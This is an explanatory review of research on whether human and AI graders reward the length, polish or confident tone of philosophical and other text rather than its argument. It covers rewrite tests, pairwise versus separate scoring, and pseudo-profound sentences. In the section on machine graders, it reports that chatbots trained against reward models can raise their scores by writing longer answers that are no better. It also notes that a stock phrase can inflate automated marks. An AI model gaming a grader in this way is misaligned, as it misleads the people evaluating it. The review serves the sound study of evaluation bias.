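# Length, fluency and confidence biases in judging philosophical text from AI systems

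## When is a preference for long, polished or confident philosophy a bias?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write essays on free will, objections to moral theories and replies to those objections. To find out how good this philosophy is, developers and researchers need a person or another language model to grade it. Either kind of grader can be swayed by a text's length, fluency and confidence cues as well as by its reasoning. Fluency is how polished and easy to read a text is, and confidence cues are words such as "clearly" or "perhaps" that signal how sure the writer is. These features are style cues, which a writer could change without changing the argument. A grader with a length bias gives longer texts higher marks than their added content deserves, and graders can have similar biases towards polish and an assertive tone.

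A philosopher who writes at length, clearly and with conviction may be doing better philosophy. Telling a bias from a fair preference requires knowing how the grading works and what counts as the same argument.

### A key or a judge

On a correctness-graded task, graders check the answer with a key, a test or a formal proof checker. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the simplest case, in which a program checks whether the output exactly matches a predefined answer, so how well the answer reads makes no difference. Writing a philosophy essay is an open-ended task, with no answer key to check against. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, describes open-ended evaluations as ones with many possible correct responses, often in fields where evaluators struggle to define objective criteria.

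Open-ended work therefore needs a judge. Experts are the obvious choice, but RAND, the American research institute, says they are slow and expensive. Many evaluators instead use an LLM judge, a large language model that marks a text or picks the better of two, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). RAND lists bias and poor agreement with experts among the method's known weaknesses.

A judge can score each text separately, say from 1 to 7, or choose between two texts in a pairwise comparison. Separate scores are harder to compare when graders use the scale differently, and a grader who sees one text at a time can miss a small difference between two good ones. Pairwise choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also don't record how much better the winner was, so a win rate, the share of comparisons that one system's texts win against another's,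 counts narrow and large wins equally. If two objections make the same argument, a slight preference for the wordier one can decide every comparison between them.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether LLM judges are more easily swayed by style when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. They took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference then flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and 9% under separate scoring. In another test, the judges assessed only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers followed them all. Separate scores were equal 85 to 93% of the time, but in side-by-side comparisons the judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered a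 tie and told them to ignore length. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already reported that pairwise comparison amplifies a preference for verbosity and an authoritative tone. Tripathi and colleagues used four models from 2024 and no philosophical essays, so their percentages are a poor guide to how a current judge treats philosophy. There is still reason to expect some such effect, because a judge choosing between two equally well-argued texts has only their style to go on.

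### Questions that nobody can look up

A more basic reason that philosophy lacks an answer key, beyond the number of acceptable answers, is that many of its questions are conceptual. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines conceptual questions as those where nobody has realistic access to a true answer, or a widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Free will, consciousness and most of ethics qualify, but the Riemann hypothesis and the question of whether some chemical causes cancer do not. Many subjects are mixed. For example, whether a set of axioms for a voting system is consistent is a mathematical question, but whether the axioms capture fairness is a conceptual one. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines conceptual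 questions more practically, as those with limited empirical evidence and no answer that anyone can verify in practice, so that people have to rely heavily on argument.

A grader who cannot check the conclusion can still examine the reasoning. Cooper and colleagues (2025) hold that philosophical arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, especially when the grader knows the context. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that people's moral intuitions about some cases depend on more than consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. A grader with no settled view of utilitarianism can still say that both objections are sensible, that the one about intuitions is more central, and that the one about infinity is nearly irrelevant if Alice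 has confined her claim to finite cases.

The evidence for this thesis is modest. Cooper and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify theoretically, and they appeal to how philosophers behave. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but those on opposite sides often agree on which arguments matter. When Cooper and colleagues built a dataset of rated critiques (short texts that argue against a stated position), raters with opposite views of one critique's conclusion still agreed closely on its strength. Raters agreed less when a critique rested on an intuition. One critique compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four raters put its strength at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Careful graders can apparently differ for reasons unrelated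 to style, so a mark that looks wrong to one philosopher is weak evidence that the judge who gave it is biased.

### Bias as an effect of the cue

Better evidence comes from changing the style cue and nothing else. This is a rewrite test: reword a text, keep its argument, and check whether the mark moves. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) contains an early formal version, in which one language model alters an answer and the researchers compare the judge's verdicts before and after. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, state the condition as an equation. Let s(q, a) be the mark that a judge gives to answer a on question q, and let T be a rewrite that preserves the facts and the logical structure of the answer. For an unbiased judge,

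E[s(q, T(a))] = E[s(q, a)],

where E stands for the expected, or average, mark. Any systematic difference between the two sides is the bias. It can run in either direction, so a judge that marks down every long answer whatever its content is biased too.

This definition allows marks to be related to length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, which score text during the training of other models. Its aim is that length should not affect the reward when answers are equally correct. The experiment used school mathematics, where one can shorten or lengthen an answer and keep it correct. Xu and colleagues used benchmark questions in mathematics, science and common sense, and neither project tested philosophical essays.

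A correlation between length and marks is much weaker evidence of bias. Suppose a judge gives 8 to every sound critique and 4 to every unsound one, and ignores length. It grades 50 long critiques, of which 40 are sound, and 50 short ones, of which 10 are sound. The long critiques average 7.2 and the short ones 4.8. Padding a critique would not raise its mark, because the whole 2.4-point gap arises from writers with sound objections having written more. Conversely, if the long critiques in a collection happen to be the weak ones, a judge that rewards length may show no correlation at all.

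Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put this in the language of causal inference. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where R is the mark, X is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of a response that differ only in the attribute under study, such as being long. When they compared this with a plain difference of averages for several reward models, the plain difference gave much larger effects of length. They suggest that "length bias" in those models may be mainly an artefact of the naive comparison. That is a result about 2024 reward models on film reviews and general questions, and it leaves open what current judges do with philosophy.

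The rewriting can itself go wrong. In one of Reber and colleagues' tests, a language model had to change whether a film review began with a vowel, but it also corrected the misspellings. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 for reasons unrelated to its opening letter. They therefore had the model rewrite the text again to restore the original attribute, and compared the two rewrites, which both had correct spelling. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) raises a similar worry about tests of length, since a longer paraphrase may change the fluency or style even if it adds no information. Comparing answers that a model produced separately avoids rewriting, but those answers may not have been equally good to begin with.

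### When style carries part of the argument

Deciding whether two philosophical texts make the same argument requires interpretation, whereas a researcher can confirm that a long and a short answer to a school mathematics problem both reach the right number.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, call length only a surface factor of quality. They split quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information in a response. When they pasted an answer three times over, adding words but no information, it won less than half of its comparisons. Answers that GPT-4 wrote to be more detailed won more often than its ordinary ones. These were general chatbot answers, and the amount of information is too coarse a measure for philosophy. A remark about Jeremy Bentham's design for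 a prison would add information to an objection to utilitarianism without strengthening the argument.

In philosophical text, added content is a new premise or inference, an example that supports a step, a reply to a likely answer, or a restriction that makes the claim easier to defend. Padding is whatever a reader could strike out without losing any of these. Alice's short clause confining utilitarianism to finite cases removes an entire objection, so a judge who gives her a higher mark for it is not showing a length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for the difference by including some pairs in which the longer response elaborates without adding facts and others in which it is more complete. A judge with a pure length bias picks the longer response in both cases, but a judge of quality has a reason to do so only in the second. A philosophical version would need a stricter rule than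 "no new facts", since a decisive addition, such as a distinction between two senses of "free", may contain no facts.

Fluency overlaps with clarity, which philosophers value. The rubric that Cooper and colleagues wrote for critiques separates the two by defining clarity as precision, meaning whether a reader who makes some effort can pin down what the text claims. A dense but rigorous proof can therefore get full marks for clarity. The rubric also allows insight and good writing to raise a middling critique's overall mark from 0.5 to perhaps 0.6. A small reward for polish is therefore legitimate if the judge was asked how good the critique is overall, but any such reward is a bias if the judge was asked how far the critique refutes its target.

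Hedges can be part of the claim itself. One example in the rubric concerns the position that the ability to remember everything makes AI agents "potentially" very dangerous. A critic replies by describing a harmless agent that remembers a great deal. That reply would work against the claim that such agents are always dangerous, but the position is only that they could be. Deleting "potentially" to make the position sound more confident would let the critic's reply refute it.

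### One objection in several versions

Bob's objection from intuition might run like this:

> Utilitarianism implies that a bystander should push one man off a footbridge if his body would stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think the push is wrong even though they accept that it saves more lives, which suggests that something besides consequences matters.

A padded version nearly doubles the length:

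> Utilitarianism has shaped moral philosophy for more than two centuries, and any fair assessment must engage with its many complexities. The theory implies that a bystander should push one man off a footbridge if his body would stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. In other words, it recommends the sacrifice of one person for the sake of several. Most people judge the push wrong even though they accept that it saves more lives, which suggests that consequences are not all that matters. This is a serious issue that deserves careful reflection.

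The argument has not changed, so a higher mark for it would be length bias. A slightly lower mark could be fair, because under Cooper and colleagues' rubric a mention of "complexities" that never names one is dead weight. The sentence that begins "In other words" is only wordy, which is acceptable under the rubric.

Bob could have spent about as many words on this instead:

> A utilitarian may reply that our aversion to pushing people comes from ordinary life, where violence does harm, and misleads us here. But the utilitarian then needs a reason to think that the intuitions in favour of utilitarianism have a better origin.

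Now the objection meets the most obvious answer to it. If the rejoinder is any good, the longer text deserves its higher mark.

A polished version is harder to assess:

> Pushing one person off the footbridge would kill him but save five others, and utilitarianism implies that the bystander should do it. Most of us recoil even though we know that more people would survive, which suggests that morality depends on more than consequences.

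The polished version reads better, but its argument has changed. Bob originally reported a moral judgement, that the push is wrong. The polished version describes a recoil instead, which a utilitarian can attribute to squeamishness. It also omits the detail that the man's body stops the trolley, and so loses the thought that the bystander uses him as a tool. If a judge gives this version a higher score, the increase understates the effect of the polish, because the argument has become slightly worse. A proper rewrite test would have to restore both points.

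The over-assertive version keeps Bob's first sentence and replaces his second:

> Everyone knows that the push is wrong, which proves beyond doubt that utilitarianism is false.

The logic is now tighter, because if the push is wrong and utilitarianism implies that it is right, then utilitarianism is false. But Bob has assumed that the push is wrong, which a committed utilitarian denies, and "everyone" is untrue. He has offered no new evidence. Under the rubric, confident wording does not affect a critique's strength as long as the reasons stay the same, though overclaiming can lower its score for correctness. A judge who scores this version above the original has rewarded the tone and missed the errors that came with it. To test tone alone, one would add "clearly" before "suggests" in Bob's original.

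## Do judges still give longer answers higher marks?

Some do, although the recent evidence is mixed. Two studies from 2026 used the same five language models as judges. Some of the models clearly favoured longer answers in one study, but none showed more than a slight preference for them in the other. Human graders also differ, with trained examiners giving long essays higher marks and trainee teachers giving them lower ones. These experiments used English exams, quiz questions, chatbot answers and school mathematics. None tested philosophical essays, so applying the results to philosophy is extrapolation.

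### Essay markers and readers

Long exam essays tend to get high marks. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between the length of a written answer and its mark. Researchers disagree about whether markers reward length itself or the fuller arguments that often come with it.

To find out, Fleckenstein and colleagues first analysed 2,389 essays that German and Swiss secondary-school students had written in English as a foreign language. The task was a little like an elementary philosophy exercise. Students had 30 minutes to argue for and against the claim that a teacher's ability to relate well to students matters more than excellent knowledge of the subject, and then to state their own opinion. Two trained raters from the company behind the TOEFL English test scored each essay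 from 0 to 5. The researchers also had a measure of each student's English proficiency that combined school grades, reading and listening tests, and the student's own view of their writing.

Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38% of the variation in marks. Adding word count raised this to 62%. Among students with the same measured proficiency, an essay that was one standard deviation longer (about 82 words) scored roughly 0.3 points higher. This large effect may not be a bias, because reading and listening tests don't measure how well someone argues, and students who argue better may have written more.

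For the second study, an experiment, the researchers picked 45 of the essays, five for each combination of three lengths and three levels of quality, so that long essays were no better on average than short ones. Then 84 trainee teachers each rated nine essays with the rubric the professional raters had used. This time the longer essays scored lower. Short essays averaged 3.11 and long ones 2.70, a large effect by the usual conventions (Cohen's d = 0.94), though the effect of quality was several times larger. The gap was widest among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

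The trainees' apparent bias against length may instead reflect the professional raters' generosity to long essays, since the experiment used the professionals' scores as its measure of quality. If so, a long essay that the professionals gave a 2 was worse than a short essay they gave a 2, and the trainees were right to mark it down. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge the problem but side with the professionals, because they find it implausible that novices would be less biased than trained raters. But this isn't so implausible, since they also cite two earlier comparisons in which experienced raters' marks followed length slightly more closely than novices' marks did. The same difficulty arises when researchers use a philosophy professor's marks to check an LLM judge for length bias, since the professor may have a length bias too.

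An answer key avoids this difficulty, because researchers can check whether the extra words helped. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In the experiment that varied length, 179 participants saw a long explanation, a short one, or only the answer with a statement of how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, one of the models, the typical long explanation had 115 words, the short one 34, and the answer without an explanation about 9.

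Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The figure was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, a difference too small to be evidence of a change.

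These participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, and they adopted the model's answer in 82% of cases. A philosopher grading an essay in her own field knows much more, but a general reader grading AI-written philosophy may know about as little as the participants did. Steyvers and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their results extend to longer answers to open-ended questions. They also cite work by Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in which people found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same. That work is closer to philosophy, because a peer review, like a philosophical critique, gives reasons for a verdict on someone else's work.

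### How machine graders came to favour length

Before large language models, developers had already built essay-marking programs modelled on human marks. Fleckenstein and colleagues mention a study in which a formula using only the word count and its square explained 53% of the variation in human ratings. On essays from a US national test, a standard scoring program gave length even more weight than the human markers did.

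When developers train a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model, which has itself learned from people's choices between answers, the chatbot can similarly raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews early work on this problem, including Shen and colleagues' (2023) finding that reward models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text makes them no more helpful. Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during this kind of training came from longer answers.

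Zheng and colleagues (2023) took answers that contained a list, padded them with reworded copies of the same items, and found that LLM judges could prefer the padded version. The review also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

Newer reward models differ in whether they favour long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* reports how often five of them scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. A model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose but only about half the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them scored the correct solution higher 81% of the time when it was concise, but only 56% of the time, close to chance, when it was verbose.

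### Five judges and their taste for padding

LLM judges differ in the same way in *Judging the Judges*, a paper by a single independent researcher, Sadman Kabir Soumik, who ran the experiments between April and June 2025. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, write a short answer to each of 50 questions and then expand it without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Five judges then chose between the two versions or declared a tie. The bias score is

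b = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer),

so a judge that always picks the longer answer scores +1, and one with no overall preference scores 0.

Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. OpenAI's GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answers at −0.12. Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which length did matter. Each paired a thorough answer of about 485 words with a version cut to roughly 40% of that length. Each of the five judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs, so neither GPT-4o nor Claude was averse to long texts in general.

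With only fifty pairs, Claude's score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer just six more times than the longer one. Choosing at random would produce a gap of at least six pairs about half the time, and a gap of at least twelve, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash's, about one time in eight. It would produce gaps as large as those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than one time in a hundred. These odds would change somewhat if a judge often declared ties. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer answers, but poor evidence that Claude penalised them.

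In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original answer. Soumik kept these pairs and counted a choice of the longer text as a sign of length bias, even though the longer text was the one without padding. His original analysis also confused an answer's position on the page with its length. The current version of the paper corrects the scores, but its results still include the claim that all five judges disliked the expansions. People who cite the paper as showing that LLM judges in general now prefer concise answers are relying on that claim, which the corrected scores contradict.

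Formatting influenced the judges more than length did. Soumik gave them the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. He showed each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first answer wouldn't look like a preference for a format. Four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On 30 of these pairs, those four judges chose the markdown version 73 to 97% of the time, while two human readers, one of them Soumik, chose it 57% of the time.

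The preference for formatting depended heavily on the subject. Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o tended to choose prose. None of the five subjects was philosophy. An essay on free will is continuous prose like a story, but its premises and steps could also be set out as a list, so it is hard to guess whether a judge's preferences would resemble those for mathematics or those for creative writing.

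### Why another study found almost no length bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. In March and April 2026, they tested 21 judges from nine providers, including recent models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The judges compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions for which human experts had already made 2,391 comparisons. For each judge, the researchers calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. A strong preference for longer answers would give a correlation well above 0.

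The highest correlation between length and verdict for any of the 21 judges was 0.010, and most were below 0.005. At 0.01, differences in length explain about one ten-thousandth of the variation in verdicts. Norman and colleagues suggest that models have become substantially less sensitive to length over the past two generations. They warn that they used a single prompt and a single measure, and do not claim that the bias has disappeared.

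Progress between generations cannot explain the disagreement with *Judging the Judges*, because all five of Soumik's judges were among the 21.

| Judge | *Judging the Judges*: preference for longer answer (b) | *Judging the Judges*: chose complete over truncated answer | *Judging the Judges*: preference for markdown (b) | Norman and colleagues: correlation of length and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
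| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

Both results could be right, because the two studies measured different things. Soumik tried to keep the content equal, so length could have decided any verdict. The answers in MT-Bench were not written as matched pairs, and one is often plainly better.

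Suppose a judge picks the better answer when one is clearly better, and the longer answer when the two are equally good. On pairs that differ only in padding, this judge would have a bias score of +1. It then judges 100 ordinary pairs, in which the longer answer is clearly better 40 times, clearly worse 50 times and equally good 10 times. The judge picks the longer answer in 50 of the 100 pairs. If the differences in length are all of similar size, the correlation is zero, because the judge's bias toward length exactly offsets the longer answers being worse slightly more often.

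Soumik's score also records only which answer was longer, while a correlation takes into account how much longer it was. A judge might prefer a 178-word answer to a 64-word one because the shorter one seems thin, but have no preference between 500 words and 600. That judge would do badly on Soumik's test but could do much better on a set of longer answers.

A judge that seems neutral about length under one prompt may not be neutral under another. Norman and colleagues used one template and switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning. Soumik asked his judges to reason step by step and apply a rubric, which brought some of them closer to human verdicts on chat answers. With this prompt, GPT-4o's length score rose from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The samples were small, so some of the increase may be due to chance.

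These differences make the two results compatible, but the correlations are smaller than expected. Even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation if the longer answers in MT-Bench are, on average, more complete. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically move the correlation between two unrelated quantities about 0.02 away from zero, yet the correlations for all 21 judges were about half that or less. The judges read the same pairs, so their results are not independent, but it is odd for every figure to be so low.

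One possible explanation is that the calculation cancelled out part of the effect. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. When the answers swap places, the sign of the length difference must also change. If they pooled the two orders without changing it, even a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a correlation of zero. Their definition of the measure leaves unclear how they combined the orders, so this is only a conjecture. They plan to release the individual verdicts, so others could check. Until then, the study is weak grounds for dropping checks on length.

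### From chat answers to philosophical essays

Neither study shows how a judge treats a long philosophical argument. Soumik's 50 questions were split evenly among mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and following instructions, and his expanded answers were about as long as a journal abstract. In a philosophical essay of several thousand words, padding could make the text look thorough, and it could also separate a premise from the conclusion that depends on it, so that a judge misses a gap in the argument. Or it could lower the mark, if the judge loses track of a good argument.

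A judge may also behave differently on philosophy than on chat answers. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by agreement with the correct labels on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, but close to the bottom on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness. Norman and colleagues measured length bias only on MT-Bench. If a judge's accuracy can change this much from one set of questions to another, its response to length may change too.

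The right length also depends on the kind of text. Fleckenstein and colleagues point out that a five-paragraph essay needs space to develop its argument, while a long email may seem rambling. In philosophy, a survey of the main replies to an objection will be poor if it is very short, but a single counterexample can refute a general claim in two sentences. A judge that expects essays might mark the counterexample down for being brief, and a test that used only essays would not reveal this error.

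Which of the two 2026 results is the better guide probably depends on what the evaluator is comparing. If one system is much stronger than the other, most pairs of essays will differ clearly in quality, and a mild preference for longer answers should change few verdicts. But developers often want to know whether a new model writes slightly better philosophy than the last one. If both models make much the same argument at different lengths, the comparison is closer to Soumik's padded pairs, on which Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer text.

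## Do polish and a confident tone earn marks that the argument does not?

Polish and tone are harder to measure than length, so researchers have used stand-ins, such as long words for ornate prose and "I'm not sure" for doubt. People trust assertive text too readily when they can't check it, and several LLM judges have marked down correct answers for expressing doubt. Polish is more complicated, because people dislike needlessly difficult prose while ChatGPT may favour it. Only one of these experiments used philosophy, and its participants read a paragraph of Descartes.

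### How easy reading passes for truth

Psychologists explain the appeal of fluent text by saying that readers mistake why it feels easy to read. Familiar and coherent sentences are easy to take in, so ease is a rough sign that a claim is true or well put. But clear type and repetition also make reading easier, and readers don't always notice when these are the cause. In an experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999), people read statements about which country a town is in. They called a statement true slightly more often when its colour stood out from the background.

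If ease of reading helps a text, difficulty should hurt it, and Daniel Oppenheimer found that it did in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). He took essays by applicants to a graduate programme and replaced many of the words with longer synonyms. Readers were less willing to admit applicants when their essays had been altered this way. In another experiment, readers saw one of two published translations of the same paragraph from Descartes's *Meditations*, and those who read the simpler one thought the author more intelligent. A hard-to-read typeface had a similar effect to complex wording. But when the printer was visibly short of toner, readers blamed the difficulty on the printer rather than the author.

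So using long words to sound clever will probably fail, at least with human readers. The results are weaker evidence of how people grade philosophy. A thesaurus often supplies a slightly wrong word, so the inflated essays may have deserved part of their penalty. And the people who read Descartes rated his intelligence rather than whether his argument works.

With AI-written philosophy, the greater danger is probably prose that reads too easily. People usually have to understand a difficult argument before they can explain it smoothly, but a language model can write an equally smooth paragraph around an argument with a missing step. A grader can therefore infer much less from how easily the model's prose reads.

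Irrelevant detail can also impress people, even when it makes a text harder to read. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant sentences about the brain to explanations of psychological findings. Laypeople and students taking a neuroscience course found bad explanations more satisfying with these sentences, but experts in neuroscience did not. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar effect in several other sciences when an explanation mentioned smaller parts or more basic processes.

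An essay on free will could gain unearned credit in this way by describing brain activity that precedes a decision without saying why it matters to freedom. Training in philosophy should help, since philosophers learn to ask what each premise contributes. But the experts in Weisberg and colleagues' study knew the science, and a philosopher who doesn't may be unable to tell whether the detail about the brain adds anything to the argument.

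### Sentences that sound deep and mean nothing

In the most extreme case, the prose is grammatical and the vocabulary lofty, but there is no argument or even a clear claim. Pennycook and colleagues (2015) called such sentences, for example "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", "pseudo-profound bullshit". Most of the sentences they tested came from websites that string impressive words together at random, and the rest were vague tweets by the wellness author Deepak Chopra. In one experiment, 198 people rated how profound the sentences were from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very").

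Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, had GPT-4 and several smaller models rate 30 of these sentences, along with ten mundane and ten motivational ones for comparison. People had rated the empty sentences 2.56 on average, and the models rated them 3.70. The exception was Tk-Instruct, a model trained on more than 1,600 tasks, which underrated even the motivational sentences.

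People gave the empty sentences an average rating of 2.56, on a scale where 2 meant "somewhat profound" and 3 "fairly profound". This suggests that the average person found some depth in sentences that had none, although Herrera-Berg and colleagues conclude that people saw through them, because 2.56 is below the middle of the scale. The models overrated the sentences more than people did. People with higher IQs tend to give such sentences lower ratings, but IQ explains only a little of the difference between people. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, tested 672 people and found a correlation of −0.28 between IQ and the ratings, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation.

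GPT-4 also overrated the mundane and motivational sentences, by about as much as the empty ones, so its ratings seem to be too high in general. Such ratings can still put texts in the right order, and GPT-4's did rise and fall with people's ratings from sentence to sentence. Flan-T5 and Vicuna, two of the smaller models, overrated only the empty sentences. That error is more worrying for anyone comparing texts, because it moves empty prose up the ranking.

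When Herrera-Berg and colleagues included one or three empty sentences in the prompt and explained that they meant nothing, GPT-4's ratings of other empty sentences fell to about the human level, while its ratings of non-empty sentences stayed the same. The examples came from the same kind of source as the test sentences, so GPT-4 may only have learned to mark down a recognisable genre. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning made no difference, but the researchers let the models produce only a single token, the rating itself, so the result can't be used to assess judges that reason before they mark.

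In one comparison, Meta's Llama 2 gave higher ratings after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences. AMSI's *Can AI be profound*, a post by the student Finn Thomas, describes a related effect inside a later model, Llama 3. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to sort 600 profound, empty and mundane statements with 98% accuracy. But the main difference in that activity was between abstract and concrete language, so profound and empty statements lay close together, and RLHF made the categories harder to separate. Thomas takes this to mean that the model has learned only what depth sounds like. However, the 98% accuracy suggests that the model's internal activity also reflects some difference between profound and empty statements, though the model may not use it when rating a sentence.

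All these models are old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the profundity test with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), tested credibility instead. It gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaningless New Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. In earlier research across 24 countries, people had rated the scientist somewhat more credible (4.34 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale), but most of the models rated the spiritual leader higher. When answering as themselves rather than as a survey participant, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 always gave the scientist's statements the lowest possible score and the spiritual leader's a score between 4 and 7.

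When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, every model judged the spiritual leader less credible. The models apparently favored jargon that matched the speaker. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, so it can't show how general this effect is, but it suggests that even fairly recent models can judge a meaningless sentence credible when it sounds right for its author.

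Newer models are better at rejecting nonsensical questions. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such questions at face value at least half the time until late 2025, when Claude models began to object to more than 70% of them. This progress may not carry over to grading, because an essay can have a weak argument without the false or meaningless premise that makes a question nonsensical.

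### Difficult prose and machine graders

Oppenheimer's readers penalised needless difficulty, but ChatGPT may reward it. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared the style of research abstracts with the quality scores that a mix of ChatGPT models had given the papers. They also had human scores for 3,000 of the papers, in six health and life sciences. In all six fields, ChatGPT's scores rose more with words per sentence than the human scores did. In clinical medicine the correlations were 0.31 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for the human scores, though in biology both were close to zero.

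Kousha and Thelwall stress that they did not test cause and effect. Papers with long sentences may report more complicated methods, which ChatGPT may reward regardless of the prose. Thelwall also gave all the human scores himself, one whole-number mark per paper, whereas ChatGPT's scores were averages of many attempts. Random error in a set of marks pulls its correlations towards zero, so some of the gap may reflect noisier human scores rather than different standards. A judge that favours dense prose would still be a problem in philosophy, where difficult writing can hide a simple mistake.

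Two researchers at the testing company Acuity Insights report more reassuring results. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) altered 545 short answers in which students explained how they would handle a workplace or classroom conflict. Their company's scoring system uses GPT-5 models to look for particular behaviours, such as offering a way to resolve a disagreement, and a formula converts the findings into a mark from 1 to 5. Random changes to about 30% of the letters made the text nearly illegible but lowered the average mark only from 3.11 to 2.98. Walsh and Ivan also report that the sophistication of the writing had little effect on the marks.

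A stock sentence promising to be "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" raised the average to 3.28. The increase was small, but it shows how a system that ignores spelling can still reward a phrase that names the right behaviour. The counterpart in a philosophy essay would be writing "one might object that" and never developing the objection.

The two studies gave the models different tasks. ChatGPT had to judge the overall quality of research from an abstract, while the Acuity system was given a list of things to find. People also do better when they mark language and content separately. *Judging the Judges* found strong preferences for markdown, but a preference for formatting is weak evidence of how judges respond to well-written sentences.

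When AI models attempted the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, the examining committee gave them high marks for style and language. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes GPT-4.1's writing as nearly indistinguishable from a professional's, but says the intricacy of the law was still a major obstacle for the models. The paper warns that such text can give non-experts a false sense that it is legally correct. A non-expert reading a polished essay on metaphysics faces much the same risk.

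### Certainty as a sign of knowledge

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of taking a speaker's certainty as a sign of knowledge. This is often sensible, since people who know a subject tend to speak about it more confidently than people who don't. But it also leads people to favor overconfident speakers. Price and Stone (2004) asked people to choose between two financial advisers who estimated the chances that stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the one who gave more extreme probabilities, even when the other's estimates matched the outcomes better.

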